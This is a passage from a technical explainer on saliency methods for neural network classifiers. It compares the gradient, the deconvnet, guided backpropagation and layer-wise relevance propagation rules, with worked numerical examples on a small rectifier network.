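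The order follows from the signs. A unit without a bias is active when its weights, multiplied by the input, add up to a positive number, so the weights of the active units *h*₁ and *h*₂ point roughly towards the input. The gradient adds the weights of *h*₁ but subtracts those of *h*₂, which moves the map away from the input. The deconvnet leaves out *h*₂ but adds the weights of the inactive *h*₃, which point away from the input. Guided backpropagation adds only weights that point towards the input. In VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary rule with the guided one layer by layer, starting from the top, and the map tended to look more like the photograph with each replacement.

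A guided map therefore looks like the photograph partly because of how the rule selects signals, even if the pixels it shows did not matter to the label. Nie and colleagues go further and describe guided backpropagation as a partial recovery of the image, which would also explain why its maps hardly vary with the class. Zheng and colleagues read such a map as the information from the input that the network used, rather than as a score for each pixel. But the guided map omits *x*₃, which the small network also used, through *h*₂, to lower its score. At best, the map shows only the information that reaches the score through positive signals.

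### What the blocked signals contained

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation can both miss inputs that count against the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) says that they cannot identify negative influence, which is not quite right. The guided map of the small network has a −2 at *x*₂, because *x*₂ weakens *h*₁, which supports the class. The evidence these methods miss is whatever acts through a unit that receives a negative signal.

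Evidence for the class can disappear in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, whose single hidden unit counts against the output:

*h* = ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

*y* = 1 − *h*

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, both *h* and *y* are 0.5. Raising either input lowers *h* and so raises *y*, and the gradient is (1, 1). The signal arriving at *h* is −1, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both set it to zero and return (0, 0). In an image classifier, a detail that helps "dog" only by switching off a unit that counts against "dog" would be missing from both maps.

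The gradient can also miss inputs that affect the output. At *a* = *b* = 1, the hidden unit is inactive and all three rules return (0, 0), even though *y* is 1 and would be 0 if both inputs were zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists all three among the methods that violate the sensitivity axiom. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) state this axiom in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero value.

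Blocking negative signals also removes the guarantee that the map is a derivative. Springenberg and colleagues say themselves that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient". In a network with one hidden layer, the guided map is at least the derivative of a related function. If we drop *h*₂ from the small network, the derivative of what remains, 2*h*₁ + *h*₃, is (2, −2, 0). With two hidden layers, there may be no such function. Take two positive inputs *a* and *b*, which pass unchanged through a first layer of rectifiers, and let

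*v* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*)

*w* = ReLU(3*b* − *a*)

*f* = *v* + *w*.

The unit *v* is active when *b* is less than 2*a*. Near the line *b* = 2*a*, the maps on either side are:

| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| *b* slightly below 2*a* | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| *b* slightly above 2*a* | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |

Moving along this line from (1, 2) to (2, 4) raises *a* by 1 and *b* by 2. The gradient implies that the output rises by 5 on either side of the line, and *f* does rise from 5 to 10. The guided map implies a rise of 5 on one side and 6 on the other. No continuous function can rise by both amounts, so the guided map is not the derivative of any continuous function. We therefore can't check a value in a guided map by changing the pixel slightly and watching the score.

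### When each rule is a reasonable choice

The gradient is the right choice for finding how the class score reacts to small changes, because it alone makes a prediction that someone can check by making those changes. Its noisy appearance is not enough reason to reject it. Mahendran and Vedaldi used all three kinds of map to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, then divided the area shared by the outline and the true object by the total area the two covered. With Krizhevsky's network, the average was 57% for the gradient, 56% for guided backpropagation and 48% for the deconvnet. Using the same fixed blob for every photograph gave 46%. The sharper lines of the guided maps gave no advantage, possibly because the outlining algorithm works better with diffuse maps. The test also measures only whether a map finds the object, which need not be what decided the label.

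Guided backpropagation is useful for seeing which fine details activate a unit. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of it to explain the network's output, and interprets the map as showing which pixels are evidence for features that raise the output. This interpretation depends on rectifiers, where a positive activation can mean that a feature is present and zero can mean that it is absent. The interpretation leaves out features that lower the output.

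Because guided maps are so detailed, some researchers multiply them by a coarser map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes combining them with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients for a class. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the product still lacks everything guided backpropagation blocked. Another variant, RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation by its signal and passes the signal only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the guided rule. A higher threshold gives a sparser map but discards more evidence for the class.

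There is less reason to choose the deconvnet today. It is still needed to reproduce Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, and if the network has no max-pooling, it can show what a unit in a low layer responds to without a photograph.

The rules are easy to confuse in software. In Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, the code for the deconvnet and for guided backpropagation differs only in which signal it rectifies. The deconvnet rectifies the signal arriving from above, while guided backpropagation rectifies it after it has passed through the ordinary derivative. Captum changes only rectifiers defined as separate modules. A rectifier written as a plain function keeps its ordinary derivative, so if a network has only such rectifiers, Captum's guided backpropagation returns an ordinary gradient map. Some researchers also limit the change on purpose. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network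 Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests both modified rules on all rectifiers and on those in the convolutional layers alone. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the assumptions behind every map, which here should include the rule and the rectifiers it was applied to.

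## Dividing up the class score with relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score layer by layer, giving each unit a share that Bach and colleagues call its relevance. A unit that lowers the score can receive a negative share, so LRP can keep the evidence that guided backpropagation blocks.

### The procedure

Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of a unit in one layer and *w*ᵢⱼ its weight in a unit *j* of the layer above. In the forward pass it contributes *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to unit *j*. All the contributions plus the bias *b*ⱼ add up to *z*ⱼ, the number that enters the rectifier. The steps are:

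1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations of every layer.
2. Choose a class. Its unit starts with a relevance equal to the class score, and all other output units start with zero.
3. Split each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that input *i* receives (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ from unit *j*.
4. Add up what each input receives from all the units it feeds. The total is its own relevance.
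5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

The formula in step 3 is the basic rule, also called LRP-0. It applies to convolutional and fully connected layers, since both compute weighted sums. A rectifier passes relevance on unchanged, and max-pooling usually gives all of it to the largest number in the window. At the input, adding the relevance of a pixel's three colour values gives one number per pixel without changing the total.

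In the small network from the earlier sections, the input is (3, 1, 2), the hidden units are (2, 3, 0) and *f* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ = 1. The hidden units contribute 4, −3 and 0 to *f*. These contributions add up to 1, which is also the relevance to divide, so each unit's relevance equals its contribution.

| | From *h*₁ | From *h*₂ | From *h*₃ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
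| *x*₂ | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| *x*₃ | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ contributed 3 and −1 to *h*₁, so the relevance of 4 at *h*₁ splits into 6 and −2. The −3 at *h*₂ splits into −1 and −2 in the same way. The input *x*₃, which was zero in the guided map, has a relevance of −2 because it strengthened a unit that counts against the class.

### What conservation requires

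Each layer in this example has a total relevance of 1. Bach and colleagues make this the defining requirement of LRP:

*f*(*x*) = … = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ = … = Σₚ *R*ₚ,

where *j* runs over the units of one layer, *i* over those of the layer below and *p* over the pixels. To meet it, they ask that every unit hand down exactly the relevance it received.

Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the shares would still add up to the score if every pixel received an equal share, or if the first pixel received the whole score. Bach and colleagues give a subtler example, in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. For the earlier function 2*a* − *b* with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, this would divide the output of 5 into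 4.29 for *a* and 0.71 for *b*. The positive share would wrongly suggest that *b* raises the output.

The basic rule gets such signs right, and Bach and colleagues show why they matter using networks they trained on handwritten digits. In images of a 4, the blank space at the top had positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. The blank pixels could have relevance only because the researchers had coded white as −1 rather than zero. Similar patterns appeared in networks with rectifiers and in networks with a smooth activation function. The rule works for both because it does not use the activation function's derivative.

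### Biases and the epsilon rule

In a network with biases, the pixels do not receive the whole score. A unit's inputs together get

*R*ⱼ · (1 − *b*ⱼ / *z*ⱼ),

and the bias absorbs the rest. If the inputs contribute 2 and the bias 1, the bias takes a third of the unit's relevance. A negative bias has the opposite effect. With contributions of 3 and a bias of −1, a relevance of 2 becomes 3 on its way down.

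Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. This restores the total but can distort the map. For 2*a* − *b* + 100, whose output was 105, the basic rule assigns 6 to *a*, −1 to *b* and 100 to the bias. Splitting the 100 equally would make the relevances 56 and 49, so *b* would again appear to support the output. It is safer to leave out the bias's share and report how far the map's total is from the class score.

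The division by *z*ⱼ is a separate problem. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1. Their sum is only 0.1, so the basic rule gives them 50 and −49. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + ε · sign(*z*ⱼ)) · *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that input *i* receives from unit *j*, and sign(0) counts as 1.

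Extreme values are rarer in a rectifier network than the formula suggests, because the layer above distributes relevance in proportion to activation, so a weakly activated unit usually receives little. The stabiliser ε therefore mainly filters out relevance at units with small sums. With ε = 1, a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on 9% of its relevance, while one whose sum is 10 passes on 91%. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the resulting map as sparser in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, because units with weak or contradictory inputs drop out.

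However, the stabiliser absorbs relevance. With ε = 1 in the small network, the hidden units receive (2, −1.5, 0), which adds up to 0.5, but the inputs receive a total of only 0.21. A very large ε absorbs all the relevance. Bach and colleagues left the stabiliser out of their digit experiments because it made relevance leak, particularly when they explained a class other than the digit's own.

Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) suggest rescaling each layer to restore its total relevance in *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*. Directly below the class score, this cancels the stabiliser's effect. For example, doubling (2, −1.5, 0) gives (4, −3, 0), the result of the basic rule. In lower layers, weak units still lose a larger fraction than strong ones, so rescaling corrects the total without removing this filtering effect.

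### Separating evidence for and against

The alpha-beta rule deals with cancelling contributions in another way. It divides the positive and negative contributions separately, so they can't cancel in the denominator:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (α · *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / *z*ⱼ⁺ + β · *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ / *z*ⱼ⁻) · *R*ⱼ, with α + β = 1.

Here *z*ⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to the unit, *z*ⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones, and the bias is included in the sum that matches its sign. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs that contributed 5 and −4.9 receive 2 and −1 instead of 50 and −49.

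The drawback is that the user, not the network, sets the balance between positive and negative evidence. In the small network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ contribute 4 and −3 to the score, and these settings give them relevance in the ratio of 2 to −1. The ratio would be the same if the contributions were 4 and −0.1.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. All the relevance goes from *f* to *h*₁ and from there to *x*₁, so both the hidden units and the inputs receive (1, 0, 0). This map has the same total as the basic rule's (6, −3, −2), but it wrongly suggests that *x*₁ alone produced the score and that there was no evidence against the class. Setting *x*₃ to zero raises the score from 1 to 4. The basic rule gives *x*₃ the right sign, but its −2 does not match the rise of 3 because removing *x*₃ also switches on *h*₃, which adds 1. LRP does not account for what an inactive unit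 would do for a different input.

This version of the rule works poorly when the class score is negative. If *h*₂ contributed −5, the score would be −1 and the rule would assign all of it to *h*₁, which would then have a negative relevance even though it supports the class.

The alpha-beta rule can also break conservation. With α = 2 and β = −1, the hidden units receive (2, −1, 0), which still adds up to 1. The unit *h*₁ has a positive and a negative contribution, and passes 4 to *x*₁ and −2 to *x*₂. But *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃) has no negative contributions. The α part of the rule doubles its relevance of −1 to −2, and the β part, which should add back +1, has no input to assign it to. The resulting map is (4, −2.67, −1.33), which adds up to 0, while the class score is 1.

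Arbabzadah and colleagues, who used these settings to explain how networks rate faces, state that relevance is conserved if α + β = 1. Conservation also requires every unit with relevance to have contributions of both signs, unless α or β is zero. A simple remedy is to use α = 1 and β = 0 for any unit with only positive contributions. The map then becomes (4, −2.33, −0.67), which adds up to 1.

Later papers put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so Bach and colleagues' α = 2, β = −1 becomes α = 2, β = 1. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, gives α = 2 and β = 1 as the defaults. Using α = 2 and β = −1 in the later formula would triple the relevance at every unit with contributions of both signs.

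The gamma rule is a newer compromise. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides relevance as the basic rule does:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢⱼ + γ*w*ᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ *a*ₖ(*w*ₖⱼ + γ*w*ₖⱼ⁺) · *R*ⱼ,

where *w*⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum includes the bias, treated in the same way. A γ of zero gives the basic rule. As γ grows, the result approaches that of α = 1, β = 0. Negative evidence fades gradually, and the balance still depends on how strong the contributions were.

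| Rule | Hidden units | Inputs | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (4, −3, 0) | (6, −3, −2) | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (2, −1.5, 0) | (2, −1.04, −0.75) | 0.21 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (2.5, −1.5, 0) | (3.41, −1.41, −1) | 1 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | (2, −1, 0) | (4, −2.67, −1.33) | 0 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

Bach and colleagues described LRP as a set of constraints that many rules could satisfy, and people chose among the rules largely by looking at the resulting maps. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues tried to derive the rules from a principle they called deep Taylor decomposition.

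A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point *x̃* from its value and derivatives there. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the first-order terms divide up its value at *x*:

*f*(*x*) ≈ Σₚ ∂*f*/∂*x*ₚ(*x̃*) · (*x*ₚ − *x̃*ₚ).

Each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the original photograph with only the building blurred out, so that the differences *x*ₚ − *x̃*ₚ are zero everywhere except at the building. Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. A search can end at an image that looks just like the original but has a score of zero, which gives an uninformative map.

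Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one unit at a time, for which root points are easy to find. The unit *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) has the value 2 at (3, 1) and reaches zero wherever *x*₁ = *x*₂. Its derivatives on the active side are 1 and −1, so the inputs receive *x*₁ − *x̃*₁ and −(*x*₂ − *x̃*₂). Different root points on this line lead to different rules:

| Rule | How it reaches the root point | Root point | Relevance of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
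|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shrink all inputs towards zero | (0, 0) | 3, −1 |
| *z*⁺ | Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| *w*² | Go to the nearest root point | (2, 2) | 1, 1 |
| *z*ᴮ, for pixels from 0 to 3 | Move each pixel towards the limit that lowers the unit | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.2, 0.8 |

For inputs that are never negative, the *z*⁺ rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Each of the four rows adds up to 2, but the relevance of *x*₂ ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative when *x*₂ is compared with 0, because any positive value lowers *h*₁. It is positive when *x*₂ is compared with 2, because the actual value of 1 lowers *h*₁ less. Relevance therefore always depends on a reference value, which the rule determines.

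Montavon and colleagues chose the root point according to the values a layer can receive. The *z*⁺ rule suits rectified activations, which are never negative. The *z*ᴮ rule suits pixels, which lie between fixed limits, and the *w*² rule is for inputs without limits.

Extending this to many layers requires another assumption. A unit deep in the network receives its relevance from the layer above, but expanding that relevance requires knowing how it depends on the layer below. Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance is the unit's activation times a positive constant, *R*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ. Samek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because *c*ⱼ depends on the activations only through sums over many units, which dilute each one's effect. The same rules then apply at every depth. The theory also requires biases to be zero or negative. For existing networks, Montavon and colleagues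 treated each positive bias as an extra unit that takes a share of the relevance.

Montavon and colleagues applied the *z*ᴮ rule to the first layer and *z*⁺ to all the others in two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet. The resulting maps covered whole objects and emphasised parts such as a shark's dorsal fin and a motorbike's wheels, whereas maps of squared derivatives were concentrated on a few pixels. In the same paper, however, the older LRP rules gave sharper maps with less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, for reasons the researchers could not yet explain.

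### Sixt and Landgraf's criticism

Samek and colleagues regard this theory as a strength of LRP, because the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) conclude that the theory cannot support the rules.

Sixt and Landgraf start from the fact that a rectifier network is linear only within regions of its input space. The derivatives are constant within a region and can change abruptly when a unit switches on or off. The first-order expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input, but otherwise its error can be arbitrarily large. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, and the rules contain no step that keeps the root point inside it. They computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers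 of ten units. Every rule they tested put some root points in a different region from the input. Some root points produced the same network output as the original input, so the difference between root point and input could not explain the output. One small, untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because such networks can have far more regions.

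They also question the constant *c*ⱼ, and the small network shows why. With α = 1 and β = 0, *h*₁ has an activation of 2 and carries the whole class score of 1, so its constant is 0.5. Lowering *x*₁ from 3 to 2.75 reduces *h*₁ to 1.75 and the score to 0.5. The relevance of *h*₁ is then 0.5, but a constant of 0.5 would give 0.875. No unit switched on or off, so the assumption can fail even within one region. Under the basic rule, the relevance of *h*₁ is always 2*h*₁, so the constant is exact.

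The most general objection is to the freedom to choose root points. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point, although the theory was meant to find something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the formula. Since the theory hardly restricts them, one can choose them to produce any map, so the theory would justify a bad rule as readily as a good one.

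None of this affects the arithmetic of LRP. The basic rule still divides the score according to the contributions, and the table of root points still correctly describes what each rule does at a single unit. But a Taylor derivation of a rule does not make its maps from a deep network trustworthy. The rule has to be justified by how its maps perform in tests.

### Using different rules at different depths

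People now seldom use one rule for a whole image classifier. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that the basic rule usually gives a noisy map when applied throughout. In rectifier networks it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and gradients become erratic as networks get deeper. With α = 1 and β = 0 throughout, the maps are smoother but contain no evidence against the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, recommended combining rules, and Samek and colleagues give similar advice:

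| Part of the network | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers and the last convolutional layers | Epsilon, or basic at the very top | Keeps evidence of both signs and filters out weak units |
| Other convolutional layers | Gamma, or α = 1, β = 0 | The effects of single pixels are hard to separate, so favouring positive contributions gives a more stable map |
| First layer | *z*ᴮ for pixels, *w*² for inputs without limits | Pixel values can be negative, and the rules for the middle layers assume that inputs are not |

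The small network can combine the basic rule at the top layer with α = 1 and β = 0 below it. The basic rule gives the hidden units (4, −3, 0). The lower rule then sends the 4 to *x*₁ and divides the −3 between *x*₂ and *x*₃, which gives the map (4, −1, −2). The map still adds up to 1, and *x*₃ again counts against the class. The lower rule creates no negative relevance of its own, but it passes on what the top layer assigned to *h*₂. It drops the −2 that *x*₂ receives under the basic rule for weakening *h*₁, so the map includes evidence against the class but still omits evidence against a feature.

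The choice of rule for each layer varies. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses maps to find faults in image classifiers, applies epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and *z*ᴮ near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes a version with a flat rule in the lowest layers. The flat rule gives all inputs of a unit an equal share, whatever their values or weights. The map then shows which region a unit took its input from, but not which pixels within it mattered.

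The best settings also depend on the network and the task. In the 2015 comparison, α = 2 and β = −1 worked well for CaffeNet but made the maps for GoogleNet too sparse. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues report that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on GoogleNet. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* compares single rules with combinations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. According to Samek and colleagues, using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout worked better on this network than a combination that included the epsilon rule. The test measured whether relevance fell on the objects a question was about, not whether it showed why the network preferred one answer to another. For a convolutional network that classifies text, the epsilon rule worked well.

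For an unfamiliar rectifier network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, partly because this leaves no parameter to set. This gives a reasonable first picture of where the supporting evidence is, but it removes all the evidence against the class. A combination of rules is therefore a better start for someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and Landgraf agree that Kohlbrenner and colleagues' version makes the map change with the class, but add that the fully connected layers can only rescale a largely fixed pattern. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 × 8 grid, this rescaling is no finer than 8 × 8.

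Where a task has an objective measure of a map's quality, Samek and colleagues recommend searching for the combination that scores best. Without one, users have usually adjusted the parameters until the maps look right. This is risky when the user wants to know whether a network relies on the wrong part of the image, because they may discard the settings that would reveal it. Fixing the rules before looking at the maps avoids this. Anyone who publishes a map should state the rule and parameters for each layer, including which convention β follows.

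## Deciding what the numbers in a map mean

The four methods give different maps for the same image and class score in the small network: (2, −3, −1) from the gradient, (2, −1, −1) from the deconvnet, (2, −2, 0) from guided backpropagation and (6, −3, −2) from the basic rule of LRP. The maps differ in how much each input matters and in whether *x*₃ matters at all.

Bach and colleagues explain the difference between the deconvnet and LRP by their aims, with the deconvnet meant to reconstruct the image and LRP the decision. If the aims do differ, the two methods should also differ in what the values in a map add up to, what happens to negative evidence, how the activations affect the map and what a value of zero means.

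### Sums, signs and activations

The relevance map adds up to 1, the class score, while the deconvnet and guided maps both add up to 0. Doubling the input to (6, 2, 4) doubles the score to 2. The relevance then adds up to 2, but the deconvnet map still adds up to 0, even if it starts from the new score. Samek and colleagues add that the deconvnet doesn't normalise its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the map. A 2 in a deconvnet map can therefore only be compared with other values in the same map, and can't be read as an amount of the score.

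Samek and colleagues illustrate how the methods treat negative evidence, using a network for handwritten digits that has no pooling. They explained the network's score for "9" on images of a 3. LRP gave negative relevance to the gap where a 9 would have a stroke, as in the earlier example of a 4, and positive relevance to the gap at the lower left, which a 9 would also have. The deconvnet map showed none of the evidence against "9".

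The same experiment shows the influence of the activations. When the 3 was slightly rotated, the LRP map followed the rotation, but the deconvnet map did not adapt to the image. In the small network, raising *x*₁ from 3 to 6 raises the score to 7 and the relevance of *x*₁ to 12, while a deconvnet map that starts from 1 stays the same. Even if the network had pooling, the switches would record only where a unit was active, not how strongly.

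### What zero stands for

Bach and colleagues want to explain a score relative to the state of greatest uncertainty. For a yes-or-no classifier, that state is a score of zero. Samek and colleagues concede that zero is less suitable for a network with many classes, since training only requires the correct class to have the highest score. With a softmax, for example, adding 10 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

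A pixel that adds 2 to each of the scores for "dog", "ball" and "cat" has a relevance of 2 for "dog" but doesn't affect the choice between the three classes. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) remove such shared contributions in *Not Just a Black Box*. They take each weight leading to a class score and subtract the average of that input's weights over all classes. The map then shows what favours "dog" over the average class.

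The basic rule also has a zero at the input, because a pixel with a value of 0 contributes nothing. Suppose the small network's pixels range from 0 (black) to 3 (white), and someone stores the image the other way round, as *x*′ = 3 − *x*. The input (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 2, 1). Reversing the signs of the first layer's weights and giving *h*₂ a bias of 6 leaves every activation and the score as they were. The picture is also the same, but the maps are not:

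| | White is 3 | White is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | (2, −1, −1) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| Basic LRP | (6, −3, −2) | (0, 6, 1) |

The deconvnet map only changes sign, as it should when larger numbers mean darker pixels. In the relevance map, *x*₁ goes from the most important input to an irrelevant one. The new map adds up to 7, and the bias accounts for the remaining −6.

*Feature salience* reports a similar effect in trained networks. A translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs brightened the area beneath it. With the usual encoding, both the deconvnet and LRP assigned more of the importance to this area when the watermark was present. Networks trained on images in which black had the highest value were about as accurate, but the watermark lowered the area's importance under the epsilon rule. The deconvnet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the area more importance, as did an edge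 detector.

A relevance map should therefore come with a statement of what zero means in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues go further with DeepLIFT, which has the user choose a reference image. The map then divides up the difference between the network's scores for the input and the reference. With a black reference image, DeepLIFT gives (6, −3, −2) for the small network under either encoding.

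### Basic LRP as gradient times input

LRP's inventors contrasted it with gradient methods, but for rectifier networks the basic rule can be computed from the gradient. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives

(2 · 3, −3 · 1, −1 · 2) = (6, −3, −2),

which is the relevance map. To see why, let *g*ⱼ be the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation *a*ⱼ, and suppose that every unit in one layer has a relevance of *a*ⱼ*g*ⱼ. This is true at the top, where the score has a derivative of 1 with respect to itself. The basic rule gives unit *i* in the layer below

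*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *a*ⱼ*g*ⱼ.

For an active unit, the rectifier leaves its input unchanged, so *a*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ and the two cancel. An inactive unit passes back neither relevance nor gradient. The relevance of unit *i* is therefore *a*ᵢ times the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ over the active units, and this sum is the derivative *g*ᵢ. The same step applies at every layer down to the pixels. Max-pooling doesn't change the result, because both methods pass their values back only to the largest input in the window.

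Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). The proof holds for networks with biases, as long as *z*ⱼ includes them. The two maps are then still equal at every pixel, but each map's total can differ from the score, as it did in the re-encoded network.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to other activation functions. The basic rule is then backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a function that passes through zero, such as tanh, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the input. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so its ratio is very large for inputs near zero. At an input of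 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. In the paper's tests, the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

For rectifier networks, the equivalence means that relevance can be computed by multiplying the gradient by the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that this involves no division, so it needs no stabiliser, which would dampen the result. The equivalence also narrows the difference in principle between LRP and gradient methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, class basic LRP as a gradient method, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes it as a first-order Taylor expansion around an input of all zeros. Bach and colleagues' objection to derivatives therefore fails for rectifier networks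 without biases.

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation remain different even after multiplication by the input:

| | Map | Map × input | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3, −1) | (6, −3, −2) | 1 |
| Deconvnet | (2, −1, −1) | (6, −1, −2) | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2, 0) | (6, −2, 0) | 4 |

The guided products add up to 4, which is what *h*₁ contributes to the score, but they leave out the −3 from *h*₂. Multiplying by the input therefore can't restore evidence that the rectifiers have blocked. The equivalence also doesn't cover LRP's other rules, such as alpha-beta and gamma.

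### Shares of the score and the effect of removal

Shrikumar and colleagues read gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that no unit switches on or off along the way. In the small network, this is often wrong:

| Inputs set to zero | Their total relevance | Actual fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 6 | 4 |
| *x*₂ | −3 | −3 |
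| *x*₃ | −2 | −3 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₃ | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Conservation guarantees only the last row, and only in a network without biases. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied, including the epsilon rule, can match the fall in score for every set of removed inputs unless the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel cannot describe how pixels act together, so removing a region that contains 40% of the relevance need not lower the score by 40%.

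Conservation also does not determine the individual shares. Bach and colleagues' counterexample, which makes each share proportional to the absolute size of the contribution, gives (0.43, 0.29, 0.29) for the small network. The values add up to 1, as they do in every layer, but all of them are positive. This rule also satisfies an additional constraint that Bach and colleagues suggest, that a larger positive contribution must never receive a smaller share than a lesser one. It fails their requirement that the signs distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, but even that requirement does not determine the size of the values.

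Reconstruction has the same problem. The pairs (3, 1), (5, 0) and (1, 2) all gave the same output earlier, so choosing among them requires some knowledge of the data.

### When the weights cancel a distractor

The two-pixel example from Kindermans and colleagues shows what goes wrong without that knowledge. One unit of the signal, the quantity to be detected, changes the pixels by (1, 0). One unit of the distractor, a disturbance in both pixels, changes them by (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give 1 for a unit of signal and 0 for a unit of distractor.

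The direction of the weights depends on the distractor. If the distractor were twice as strong in the second pixel, with direction (1, 2), the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), even though the signal had not changed. If instead the signal also appeared in the second pixel at half strength, the weights would become (2, −2), the same direction as before. The weights describe how to extract the signal and need not resemble it.

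This model has no rectifiers, so the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return the weights, (1, −1), when the backward pass starts from 1. None of these methods shows the signal. For the earlier input (4, 3), where the disturbance is 3, the basic LRP map is (4, −3), the sum of (1, 0) from the signal and (3, −3) from the distractor. The distractor's two contributions cancel in the forward pass, but the map displays both. If the disturbance, such as a change in lighting, rises to 10, the map becomes (11, −10), while the output is still 1. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in basic LRP maps to such contributions.

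One can defend (4, −3) as a correct account of the function, because raising the second pixel alone from 3 to 4 lowers the output to 0. But brighter light raises both pixels and leaves the output unchanged. The map therefore describes the effect of editing individual pixels, and a reader may mistake it for a description of the scene.

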